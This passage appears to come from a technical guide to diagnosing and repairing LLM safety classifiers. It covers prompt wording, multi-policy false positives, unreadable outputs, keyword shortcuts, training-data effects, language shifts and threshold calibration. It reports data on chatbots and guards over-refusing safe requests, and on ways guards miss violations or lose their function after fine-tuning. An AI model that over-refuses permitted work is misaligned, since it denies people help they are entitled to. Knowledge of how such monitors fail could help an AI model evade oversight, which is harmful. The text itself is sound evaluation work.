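### The wording of the question and the procedure

The procedures in Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark of workplace requests question the model in different ways. In the simplest procedure that treats the nine policies separately, the model judges whether the request complies with each one. In a variant, it judges whether the request is associated with the action that each policy forbids. In another, it writes a step-by-step plan for carrying out the request, then judges whether the plan breaks each policy. The most elaborate procedure in the table below combines both changes and has the model write an argument for each side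 before answering.

Each cell gives the number of compliant requests flagged, out of 120, followed by the number of violations flagged, out of 105.

| Procedure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each policy | 120 / 105 | 120 / 105 | 120 / 105 |
| Ask about the forbidden action | 53 / 56 | 74 / 92 | 73 / 79 |
| Ask about a plan for the request | 120 / 105 | 119 / 103 | 120 / 103 |
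| Combine both changes | 23 / 32 | 56 / 61 | 50 / 61 |
| Combine both and argue each side first | 4 / 9 | 118 / 104 | 2 / 6 |

With the first procedure, all three models flagged every request. Asking about the forbidden action restored between 46 and 67 passes on compliant requests, while the plan alone made almost no difference. With the procedure in the last row, Llama and the smaller Gemma model passed nearly every request, but Gemma 3 4B again flagged nearly every one. A procedure that stops one model from over-flagging may therefore not help another.

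Most of these changes affected how readily the models flagged requests more than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama went from 225 flags to 13, but its J never exceeded 0.11 in these rows. Gemma 3 4B benefited more from the question about the forbidden action, which gave it a J of 0.26.

One possible explanation for the effect of that question is a tendency to answer "no". A model that usually answers "no" would flag most requests when the question is whether a request complies, and pass most when the question is whether it is associated with something forbidden. The experiment doesn't separate this tendency from other effects of the wording, but an operator can do so with the four versions of the prompt above.

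Even small changes in wording can affect much stronger models. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model graded six models' answers using 12 versions of the grading prompt. It graded between 13% and 38% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the version. Across all six models, the harmful share varied by an average of 13.4 points, and versions that differed only in surface wording accounted for as much as 10.8 of those points. One paraphrase is therefore too few to check how much a classifier's flag rate depends on the wording, and three or four give a better idea.

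### Many policies joined by "or"

Asking about each policy separately also adds up false positives. The classifier flags a request if any of the checks flags it, so a compliant request must get through all of them. Suppose there are k policies, and each check wrongly flags a share p of compliant requests. If the errors are independent, a compliant request gets through all k checks with probability (1 − p)^k, and the false-positive rate for whole requests is

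1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False-positive rate per policy | 3 policies | 9 policies | 20 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 37% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 61% | 88% |
| 15% | 39% | 77% | 96% |
| 40% | 78% | 99% | 100% |

Mistral 7B flagged 92 of the 120 compliant requests (77%) in Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark when it checked the nine policies one at a time. By the formula, this corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 15% per policy, which is poor but far from flagging everything. The same model flagged only 46 compliant requests when all nine policies were in a single prompt. Keeping the rate for whole requests at 5% with nine separate checks would require each check to wrongly flag only about 0.6% of compliant requests.

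In the bottom row of the table, a model that passes 60% of compliant requests on each separate check still flags 99% of them overall. The three models that flagged every request may therefore have given different answers to different questions. To find out, the operator would have to log the verdict for each policy, because the totals alone can't be used to tell.

Joining policies by "or" can also make recall look better than it is. If each policy has a false-positive rate of 15%, a classifier that never recognised the policy a request broke would still flag 73% of violations under at least one of the other eight. Mistral flagged 100 of the 105 violations in this procedure, but it named the right policy and no other for only two of them.

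The formula assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If all nine checks wrongly flagged the same 10% of compliant requests, the overall rate would stay at 10%. If their errors never coincided, it would be 90%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) combined two safety monitors, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each set to flag 1% of benign requests. At least one of them flagged 1.8% of benign requests, close to the 2.0% that independence predicts. One model checking several related policies would probably repeat its errors more often than two different models do, so the formula may overstate the problem in that case.

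### Policies too complex for the model

Putting all the policies in a single prompt avoids adding up separate errors, but the model then has to apply a long text correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. It paired each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot with three policies, and models had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

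The policies have three levels of difficulty. The first has about 16 rules that apply independently. The second has about 29 rules, some of which are exceptions or conditions that change how others apply. In one example, a user's deadline and pressure from an editor trigger an exception. The exception waives the usual rule about legal disclaimers but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve. The third has about 33 rules with a similar structure, but they use invented concepts that the model has to learn from the policy.

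The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the right rules, at the first, second and third levels. In the last column, the model judged one rule at a time.

| Model | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54% / 35% / 13% | 48% / 52% / 12% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 39% / 2% / 0.2% | 47% / 42% / 8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 37% / 2% / 0% | 38% / 28% / 5% |
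| FlexGuard 8B | – | 27% / 6% / 1% |
| DynaGuard 8B | – | 7% / 0% / 0.1% |

Both gpt-oss-safeguard models handled independent rules but almost never got a case exactly right when rules interacted. They recovered most of their accuracy when they judged one rule at a time, so they could apply the rules but not combine them. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of this approach, because the benchmark also identified which parts of the policy were relevant to each rule, work an operator would have to do in advance. The two 8-billion-parameter guards did badly on interacting rules even with that help.

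Exact agreement on a set of rules is much harder than deciding whether to flag a request, so these percentages do not predict a classifier's recall or false-positive rate. But the errors Zhang and colleagues describe suggest how complexity leads to both failures. With independent rules, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea, which can cause false flags. When rules had exceptions, models often applied one that didn't fit the situation, which could lead them to flag the exception wrongly or excuse a real violation.

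An operator can check for this cause by rerunning requests that the classifier got wrong, with the policy cut down to the one relevant rule and any exceptions to it. If this corrects the verdict on a good number of requests, the policy as written is too complex for the model. If the verdicts stay wrong, shortening the policy won't be enough. The test should include compliant requests as well as violations, because a shorter policy might simply make the model flag less.

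### Output that is not a verdict

A program has to turn the model's text into a flag or a pass. If it can't find a readable verdict, it uses a default, which can cause over-refusal or under-refusal. Suppose the same share u of outputs is unreadable for safe and unsafe requests, and the readable outputs have a recall R and a false-positive rate F. If unreadable outputs count as "unsafe", the measured recall is u + (1 − u)R and the measured false-positive rate is u + (1 − u)F. If they count as "safe", the rates are (1 − u)R and (1 − u)F. In both cases, J shrinks from R − F to (1 − u)(R − F).

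For a good classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the results are:

| Unreadable outputs | Default "unsafe": recall / false-positive rate | Default "safe": recall / false-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 93% / 37% | 63% / 7% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 99% / 91% | 9% / 1% | 0.08 |

In the last row, the same model appears to flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on one line of code. Excluding unreadable outputs from the calculation hides the problem, because a live system has to handle those requests somehow.

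A general model may refuse to classify a request because the text is offensive or dangerous. In SafePyramid, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases when given the whole policy, and FlexGuard refused 7.0% when judging single rules. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases from the scores and reported them separately. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, instead counted every content-policy refusal as a verdict of "hateful".

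Counting refusals as flags makes sense only if models refuse much more often on violations, but they also refuse harmless tasks. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text without the hate, and they refused between 3% and 33% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Refusals were most common in the dataset with the most references to social groups. A classifier that treated refusals as flags might over-flag compliant requests that merely mention such groups.

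Using the wrong prompt template can also make output unreadable or unreliable. Developers train chat models and guards on a specific prompt layout, with markers around each turn. If the layout differs, the model may continue the text instead of judging it, or give its verdict in an unexpected form. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested five guards with seven prompt templates, most of them written for other models. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points, while Qwen3Guard 8B's stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. Some guards tolerate a wrong template, but an operator should start with the one in the developer's documentation.

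Models can also fall into loops. In LatchBio's test of guards on biology tasks, WildGuard was supposed to return a line stating whether the request was harmful, yes or no. On long stretches of genetic data, it sometimes wrote "Harmful transcription: no" over and over, or invented a DNA-like sequence. A program that searches for the word "no" would count the repeated line as a pass, although WildGuard had given no verdict on the request. A stricter program would find no verdict and use its default. None of the other five guards behaved this way, so long input does not always cause loops.

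*ThinkGuard* (2025) found similar faults on ordinary text. Llama Guard 2 sometimes added repeated and conflicting labels to its answer, and Llama Guard 3, with examples in its prompt, occasionally just repeated "unsafe". This repetition is harmless if the program reads only the first label. But a program that looks for "safe" anywhere in the text will pass every request, even when the output is perfect, because "unsafe" contains "safe".

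Reading the probabilities of the verdict words avoids most parsing errors, but it can hide a broken prompt, because it produces a score even when the model was about to write something else. In that case, the two words may have only a tiny share of the total probability, so the operator should record their combined probability as well as the score.

Evaluators can easily rule out unreadable output as a cause if they count it. In Safety-Flag, the program failed to read only 2 of 8,388 outputs, so Llama's over-flagging there can't have come from a label assigned by default to unreadable outputs.

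### An order for the checks

Faults in the output can distort every other test, so the checks should start there.

1. Read 50 raw outputs, including some from the longest requests. Count refusals, loops and other unreadable answers separately from flags and passes.
2. Confirm the template against the developer's documentation, and use a few obvious requests to make sure the program hasn't reversed the labels.
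3. Swap the answer labels, then reverse the question, keeping the requests the same. Record the flip rate each time.
4. Try three or four paraphrases of the question and compare J as well as the number of flags.
5. If there are several policies, log the verdict on each one and calculate its false-positive rate separately.
6. Rerun the remaining errors with only the relevant rule in the prompt.

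## Causes in the training data and in unfamiliar input

If a classifier still gives one-sided answers after those checks, the cause may be what it learned. Its training data may have linked certain words to one label, contained mostly safe or mostly unsafe requests, or covered only some kinds of harm. Later training can also damage it, and a classifier that works well in English can fail on requests in an unfamiliar language.

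Three versions of one guard, trained by the same method on different public datasets, show how much the training data matters. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, built the guard, LR-GUARD, on Llama-3.1-8B, the general model that flagged most benign items in Safety-Flag. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

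| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 16% / 10% | 18% / 12% | 4% / 14% |
| WildGuardMix | 40% / 6% | 6% / 13% | 5% / 9% |
| ToxicChat | 12% / 28% | 7% / 37% | 1% / 15% |

On the Aegis test, the version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 40% of compliant prompts, while the version trained on ToxicChat missed 28% of violations. Size can't explain the difference, because all three versions have the same base. Some of these errors probably reflect different labelling standards. A guard trained on a dataset with a broad definition of harm learns to flag prompts that are labelled safe under a narrower one. An operator whose policy follows the narrower definition would still consider this over-flagging.

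### Alarming words as a shortcut

If nearly every training request that contains the word "bomb" is a violation, a model can do well in training by flagging the word, without learning to judge what the user wants. A model that relies on this shortcut flags compliant requests that contain alarming words and misses violations that contain none. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a family of open guards, many synthetic training sets contain too few hard negatives to prevent this shortcut.

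The best-known test for the shortcut is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit, such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person. Röttger and colleagues tested chat models, not classifiers. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. They attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning too much sensitivity to particular words. But they noticed that the model usually recognised a safe context, such as a video game, and refused anyway, so misreading the word is not the whole explanation.

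A classifier that flags everything will have a high false-positive rate on XSTest, so a high rate doesn't prove that a classifier relies on keywords. Llama-3.1-8B's rate in Safety-Flag, for example, dropped sharply when Hu swapped the answer letters. To isolate the effect of keywords, a test has to change only the keywords or keep them and change the rest of the request.

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, did both with Chinese legal and compliance questions. A typical question asks whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal law. Chen first tested two general decision models, which output a probability instead of writing text. The smaller, with 322 million parameters, flagged 85 of 238 compliant questions (36%). The larger, with 8 billion, flagged 215 (90%). The larger model's accuracy implies that it also caught all but two of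 the 369 violations, so it flagged nearly everything.

Chen then kept the sensitive words fixed and varied the phrases that mark a request as a legal inquiry. An untuned model's risk score stayed above 0.88 whatever the phrasing. After training on labelled examples from this field, the 322-million-parameter model scored benign inquiries at 0.003 and attacks at 0.992. Inserting criminal-law terms into neutral questions raised the untuned model's false alarms by 84% but hardly affected the trained model.

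This is the most direct evidence for the shortcut, because the words themselves changed. But Chen gives no sample size, and the prompts may not be typical. If the scores above 0.88 came from the smaller model, they don't fit its main result, in which it passed 64% of the compliant questions.

Tests that vary the number of alarming words in a prompt give weaker evidence but cover more guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject, a set of benign prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection. The published percentages imply 113 prompts at each level. IBM's Granite guard flagged 2 of the prompts with one such word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard's count rose from 0 to 4, and Llama Guard 4's from 0 to 3. Only Granite's increase is large enough to be convincing, and prompts with three such words may also differ from the others in other ways. ShieldGemma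 flagged none at any level, which may just be because it flags few prompts of any kind.

The shortcut also lets violations through. The guard in *GLiGuard* (2026) missed some requests for persuasive misinformation that looked like ordinary writing tasks. Some of its other apparent misses were probably correct, because the benchmark labels were questionable. A prompt about wiping out the competition was labeled harmful, as was a request for the personal data of Frodo Baggins. If training data contains labels like these, a model that learns them accurately will react to the words.

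Pairing safe and unsafe examples should discourage the shortcut, but only if both examples contain the alarming word. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes instructing a model to include words such as "bomb" and "TNT" in unsafe prompts about explosives. It also describes pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. However, "bomb" appears only in the unsafe half of that pair. To keep the guard from treating "bomb" alone as a sign of danger, the data also needs safe requests that contain it, such as a question about the history of the atomic bomb.

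The kind of supervision may matter too. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained one guard to label prompts and mark the words that make them unsafe, and a baseline to give only the label. The guard that also marked words had a lower false-positive rate on XSTest in most cases. A model that has to mark the unsafe words seems to learn more about when a word is harmless.

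A classifier that does well on XSTest can still over-flag other prompts. The LR-GUARD version trained on WildGuardMix flagged only 4% of the safe XSTest prompts and missed 4.5% of the unsafe ones, but it flagged 40% of compliant prompts in Aegis. Operators should therefore test the words that matter in their own traffic. One way is to take 20 compliant requests that the classifier flagged, replace the alarming word in each with a neutral one, and see how many flags disappear. The reverse test adds the alarming word to harmless requests that the classifier passed.

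### Whether safety training of the base model adds to the shortcut

Many guards start from a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests. That training might leave the guard more sensitive to alarming words. The XSTest results are compatible with this idea. Mistral 7B, which its developer intentionally left unmoderated, fully or partly refused only 1.6% of the safe prompts, far fewer than Llama 2. But it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts, and the comparison is only correlational because the two models also differ in size, developer and training data.

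Röttger and colleagues also gave Mistral a system prompt that told it to be safe. The share of safe prompts it refused, fully or partially, rose from 1.6% to 18.8%. The model stayed the same, so the instruction must have caused the increase. Because the experiment tested the effect of a prompt, it provides little evidence about training.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of training. It used 61 benign texts containing words such as "ignore" and "override" to test models trained to resist prompt injection. Models with a defence called StruQ refused about 70% of the texts, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Models with another defence, SecAlign, refused 3% to 7% of the ordinary texts but 45% to 65% of those about security. The models' shortcuts thus varied with their defence training. These models act as agents rather than request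 classifiers, so the figures may not apply to safety classifiers.

LR-GUARD is evidence against any lasting effect from the base model's safety training. Its base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had been through Meta's safety training, yet the guard still passed 96% of the safe XSTest prompts. Settling the question would require giving safety training to one of two copies of a base model, then training both as classifiers on the same data. Until then, safety training of the base is a plausible contributor to over-flagging, but an operator has little reason to reject a guard because of it.

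### The ratio of safe to unsafe examples

The earlier derivation of the majority answer implies that a model trained mostly on safe examples should lean towards passing requests. The Qwen team observed this in preliminary experiments that started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. After the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model began to pass some borderline requests it had previously flagged. The team's report doesn't quantify the change.

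The team then used the effect to create Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial":

1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, it trained models with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that one was strict and the other loose.
3. It used these models to label the second half. Where their verdicts conflicted, the example became "controversial".
4. It exchanged the two halves and repeated the process.

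In a further round, the team used the larger Qwen3-32B to correct labelling errors. "Controversial" therefore began as a label for requests whose verdict depended on the mix of training examples, whether or not people disagreed about them.

The report is inconsistent about which ratio of safe to unsafe examples produced which model. It describes the strict model as trained with extra safe examples and the loose one with extra unsafe examples, but the team's preliminary finding suggests that extra safe examples make a model looser. The two descriptions were probably swapped. Anyone reproducing the method should first check on a small sample which ratio makes the model stricter.

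In theory, doubling the safe examples shifts the ideal score by ln 2, or about 0.7, towards passing. That would lower recall from 84% to 74% for a classifier with a d′ of 2, and from 58% to 6% for one with a d′ of 0.4.

The results for LR-GUARD partly fit this account. Its published error rates imply that about 7% of the ToxicChat test prompts are violations, compared with 44% in WildGuardMix and 54% in Aegis. If the training sets have similar proportions, the version trained on ToxicChat should under-flag on the other two sets, and it did. But the share of violations does not explain why the version trained on WildGuardMix flagged so many compliant Aegis prompts, since its training data probably contained a smaller share of violations than Aegis. Different labelling standards explain this better.

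Qwen3Guard's two modes show that no single boundary suits every benchmark. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 83 in loose mode and 70 in strict mode. On the first Aegis dataset, it has 76 in loose mode and 91 in strict mode. The published average of 89.3 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever mode did better on each. An operator has to choose one mode, which lowers the average to 86.2 (loose) or 85.6 (strict). PolyGuard 7B averages 87.0 in the same comparison, which is below the published average but above both single-mode averages.

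### Harms outside the guard's policy

A guard trained on a few kinds of harm may pass the others, however clearly a request breaks the operator's policy. Suppose a share u of violations falls outside the guard's coverage, and the guard flags these no more often than compliant requests. With a recall of R on the violations it covers and a false-positive rate of F, its overall recall is

(1 − u)R + uF.

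If R is 90%, F is 5% and half of the violations are outside the guard's coverage, recall falls to 47.5%. Lowering the threshold won't help much, because the guard can't distinguish the uncovered violations from compliant requests.

ShieldGemma, whose four standard policies cover sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, is the usual example of a classifier that misses harms outside its policies. In the Qwen team's tests, the 9-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 82 on OpenAI's moderation data but only 61 on HarmBench, whose requests also cover areas such as misinformation. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so an F1 of 61 corresponds to a recall of about 43%, compared with about 98% for Llama Guard 3 8B. ShieldGemma's 27-billion-parameter version had a recall of about 40%. This suggests that the problem isn't a lack of general ability, because a model three times as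 large should then have missed fewer harmful requests.

The evidence that coverage is the cause is still indirect. The Qwen team was testing competitors' models and did not publish ShieldGemma's recall for each kind of harm. ShieldGemma has also produced conflicting results in other tests, and its 2-billion-parameter version caught most of the harmful requests that Harsh and colleagues took from HarmBench and a similar collection. The policy text in the prompt may therefore matter as much as the original training.

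Calculating recall separately for each kind of violation would help identify why a particular guard misses them. If it catches most threats and hate speech but almost no fraud, poor coverage of fraud is the likely cause. If it misses a similar share of every kind, the threshold or a weak signal is more likely. An operator can often predict gaps in coverage by comparing their policy with the guard's categories. Qwen3Guard, for instance, covers copyright and political misinformation, which ShieldGemma's standard policies do not mention. Neither guard has a category for employees' requests for a company's trade secrets, although such requests are forbidden in Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark.

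Finer categories may help too. HaloGuard 1.0 divides its policies into 2,940 subcategories, which its developer used to generate training data. The developer reports that the 0.8-billion-parameter version had an average miss rate of 9.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3% on seven benchmarks. The method also changed several other things, so these figures don't show how much the subcategories contributed.

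### Damage from later fine-tuning

Operators sometimes train a guard further for their own field, and even harmless training data can damage it. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of harmless instructions and answers. They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts before and after this training and searched its output for words of refusal. Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter guard from IBM, refused 17 of the prompts before and none after. WildGuard fell from 7 refusals to 1, while Llama Guard 3 rose from 1 to 3.

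Chance can't explain Granite's fall, even with only 20 prompts, but refusal rate is a poor measure for guards because they are supposed to answer "unsafe" or "yes" rather than apologise and decline. Llama Guard 3 refused just one prompt before any further training, although it catches most harmful requests in other tests. After training, Granite neither refused nor gave harmful help on any of the 20 prompts. It may have lost its ability to recognise harm, or it may only have stopped answering in a fixed form.

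Measurements inside Granite suggest something worse than a change of format. In its last layer, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts no longer differed, and they had no similarity to the original activations. A numerical fault during training might also cause such a complete breakdown, and a second run with a different random seed would help to check this. In a larger test of WildGuard, the share of attacks that drew a harmful response rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Another model judged those responses, so these figures are not miss rates either.

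Training on labelled data from a narrow field does less damage. Chen tested the 322-million-parameter model on 2,100 general safety questions before and after training it on compliance questions. Recall and J below are calculated from the published counts.

| Version | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.3% | 24.7% | 30.0% | 0.05 |
| Trained on compliance questions | 56.8% | 27.0% | 24.1% | −0.03 |
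| Trained with general examples mixed in | 65.0% | 19.8% | 34.4% | 0.15 |
| *Never flags* | *67.0%* | *0%* | *0%* | *0* |

Narrow training made the model slightly worse on general questions, and adding 458 general examples more than reversed the loss. But all three versions are less accurate than a classifier that never flags, so the model had little general ability to begin with. After any further training, an operator should rerun the guard's original test set, count unreadable answers separately, and compare both error rates with the old ones.

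### Unfamiliar languages

A request in a language that was rare in training can weaken a classifier's signal, shift its bias, or both. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested this with LinguaGuardBench, in which guards judge an AI agent's next action rather than the request alone. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the agent's history, the proposed action and the correct verdict unchanged. The table shows the largest change in each error measure, in percentage points, for some of the 19 guards in the study. Not every change is statistically significant.

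| Guard | Recall in English | False-positive rate in English | Largest change in recall | Largest change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54% | 17% | −7.4 (Amharic) | −1.4 (Amharic) |
| Safiron 8B | 41% | 18% | −3.4 (Turkish) | −0.6 (Amharic) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86% | 26% | −3.1 (Swahili) | +2.5 (Amharic) |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89% | 7% | −3.1 (Turkish) | +3.6 (German) |
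| ShieldAgent 7B | 92% | 44% | +2.3 (French) | −7.6 (German) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 30% | 0 | +2.8 (Amharic) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 35% | 0 | −1.0 (German) |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 98% | 34% | +1.7 (Amharic) | +5.0 (Amharic) |

All the significant losses of recall occurred in guards below 10 billion parameters, while open guards with 12 to 30 billion mostly blocked more safe steps instead. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this pattern a tendency, and it has several exceptions. TS-Guard is small but blocked more safe steps in German, Turkish and Amharic. ShieldAgent, also small, blocked fewer safe steps in every language and kept its recall. Qwen 3.8 27B barely changed, and the only significant change for GLM 5.2, a much stronger model, was a 1.1-point fall in its false-positive rate on French.

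A guard's performance in English may predict its loss of recall in translation better than its size does. Qwen 3.5 4B and AgentDoG 4B are among the smallest guards in the study, but they caught at least 98.9% of unsafe steps in English and lost no recall in translation. The guards that lost the most recall had already missed many unsafe steps in English. When a guard scores a violation only slightly above its threshold, a small change in the input is enough to push the score below it.

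Most of the average changes are small, but the changes for particular requests can be large. Translating a request for a highly rated Paris hotel into Turkish raised the share of the 26 related steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Translating a different request into Swahili lowered its block rate from 92% to 33%. The benchmark has only 58 distinct requests, so a few of them can determine a guard's average, and the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

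The effect could be larger on request classifiers, which see only the user's request. An agent guard can also read the agent's history, which stayed in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard in the study, gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) tested request guards directly on 354 prompts in six written forms of Bangla, including standard Bangla, Bangla in Latin letters, mixtures with English, and regional dialect. Qwen3Guard 4B caught 55% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 13% of the others. NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron guard caught 42% and flagged 36%, for a J of only 0.06. The prompts had no English version for comparison, so language may not be the only cause. Some labels are also doubtful. One prompt labeled unsafe is only a question about whether the system is protected against attacks that reveal its prompt,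 so a guard that passes it is arguably right.

Hassan and Hossain's own guard, a small classifier trained on Bangla, had the opposite problem of refusing too much. When it was placed in front of a 1-billion-parameter chat model, users got refusals on 61% of the compliant dialect prompts, compared with 33% in standard Bangla. The dialect prompts came from a separate hate-speech collection, so they differ in content as well as language. Still, people who write in dialect could face many more refusals than the overall rate suggests.

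Training data can cause this kind of over-flagging if most foreign-language examples are attacks, because the classifier then learns to treat the language itself as a sign of a violation. HaloGuard's developer tried to avoid this by including both safe and unsafe examples in each of 46 languages. An operator can check for the problem by translating labelled requests into each language users write in, then comparing recall and the false-positive rate with the English results. Long requests with several tasks deserve particular attention because their classification changed most often in LinguaGuardBench.

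## Repairing the classifier

If a classifier reliably ranks violations above compliant requests, a new threshold may be the only repair it needs. If it can't tell them apart, adjusting its scores won't help, and the operator has to change how the model produces its verdict, train it further or replace it. It makes sense to start with the repairs that take minutes and leave the model unchanged.

### Moving the threshold

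A threshold sweep with a good AUROC shows that a better threshold exists. To choose it, the operator needs labelled requests that resemble the classifier's real input, half for choosing the threshold and half for measuring the result.

Suppose each half has 100 violations and 400 compliant requests, and a sweep on the first half gives these counts:

| Threshold | Violations flagged (of 100) | Compliant requests flagged (of 400) | J |
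|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 71 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 86 | 40 | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 94 | 100 | 0.69 |

At the default threshold, the classifier flags almost nothing. J is highest at 0.05, but that threshold flags 10% of compliant requests. If the operator can accept flagging only 5% of them, or 20 of the 400, the best threshold in the table is 0.1. On the second half of the data, this threshold might flag 68 violations and 19 compliant requests. Those are the figures to report, because a threshold usually performs slightly better on the data used to choose it.

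The false-positive rate is still uncertain. The Wilson interval for 19 flags among 400 requests runs from 3.1% to 7.3%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a stricter guarantee. If a share q of m compliant requests score above the chosen threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false-positive rate is no higher than

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

For q = 5%, m = 400 and δ = 5%, the limit is 11.8%. Reducing the added margin to one percentage point would take about 18,400 compliant requests. The guarantee is conservative because it holds for every possible threshold at once. It does not limit how many violations the classifier will miss.

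Default thresholds can be far from the best ones. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. Both guards also under-flagged in Safety-Flag, so lowering the threshold could plausibly repair them. But Lipton and colleagues showed that maximising F1 tends to produce low thresholds, so an operator who wants few false flags may need a higher one. Changing the threshold had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, a general model that over-flagged in the same test.

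Some guards have a coarser setting that works the same way. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard 8B with its "controversial" verdict counted as either unsafe or safe. Counting it as safe instead of unsafe raised the guard's F1 on requests from 76.5 to 83.7 but lowered its F1 on responses from 81.3 to 79.1. An operator who uses one guard for both requests and responses should therefore choose the setting separately for each.

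A good threshold can also become wrong when the policy changes. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues found that guards that do well at one level of strictness can do much worse at another. Their guard addresses this by giving a continuous risk score, so an operator can adjust the strictness without retraining.

### Correcting label bias without labelled requests

An operator with no labelled requests can estimate the model's label bias and subtract it. Let ℓ(x) be the log-odds of flagging request x, which is the logarithm of the probability of "flag" divided by the probability of "pass". Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, subtracts the log-odds for an input with no content, such as "N/A":

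ℓ_corrected(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(N/A).

If a model gives "N/A" a 90% probability of being a violation, the correction lowers a request's score of 95% to 68% and another's score of 70% to 21%. The model still flags the first request but now lets the second through.

Batch calibration estimates the bias from M unlabelled requests instead. It averages the probabilities of "flag" and "pass" over the batch and subtracts the log-odds of those averages:

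ℓ_corrected(x) = ℓ(x) − ln(average P(flag) / average P(pass)).

Both methods subtract the same number from every score, which is equivalent to moving the threshold and leaves the AUROC unchanged. They can also move the threshold to the wrong place. For example, a good guard might correctly give "N/A" only a 2% chance of being a violation. Contextual calibration would treat this correct score as a bias towards passing, and the guard would then flag every request that scored above 2%.

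With two labels, batch calibration flags every request that scores above the batch average. If the scores of compliant requests are spread evenly around that average, it will flag about half of them, even when only 1% of the batch is violating. It is therefore safest on a batch with roughly equal numbers of compliant and violating requests, which an operator can rarely assemble without labelling some requests.

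*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration methods on nine open guards and found that contextual calibration helped, particularly where there was no labelled validation set. The goal was to make the guards' confidence match their accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that contextual calibration cures over-flagging. Testing it on a hundred hand-labelled requests would show whether it helps a particular classifier.

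If swapping the answer labels changes many verdicts, averaging the log-odds from both label orders is a more direct correction. It cancels any constant preference for a letter or position and needs no labeled examples, but it doubles the number of model calls.

### Why temperature scaling changes no verdicts

Temperature scaling is a standard remedy for overconfidence. It divides the log-odds by a positive number T, chosen on labelled data, before converting them to a probability. If T is above 1, every probability moves closer to 50%. But dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of the log-odds, so every probability stays on the same side of 50%. At the usual threshold of 50%, the classifier makes the same decisions as before.

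Hu fitted one temperature for each of the six general models in Safety-Flag and measured calibration using expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Model | Temperature | Calibration error before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1 times |
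| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0 times |
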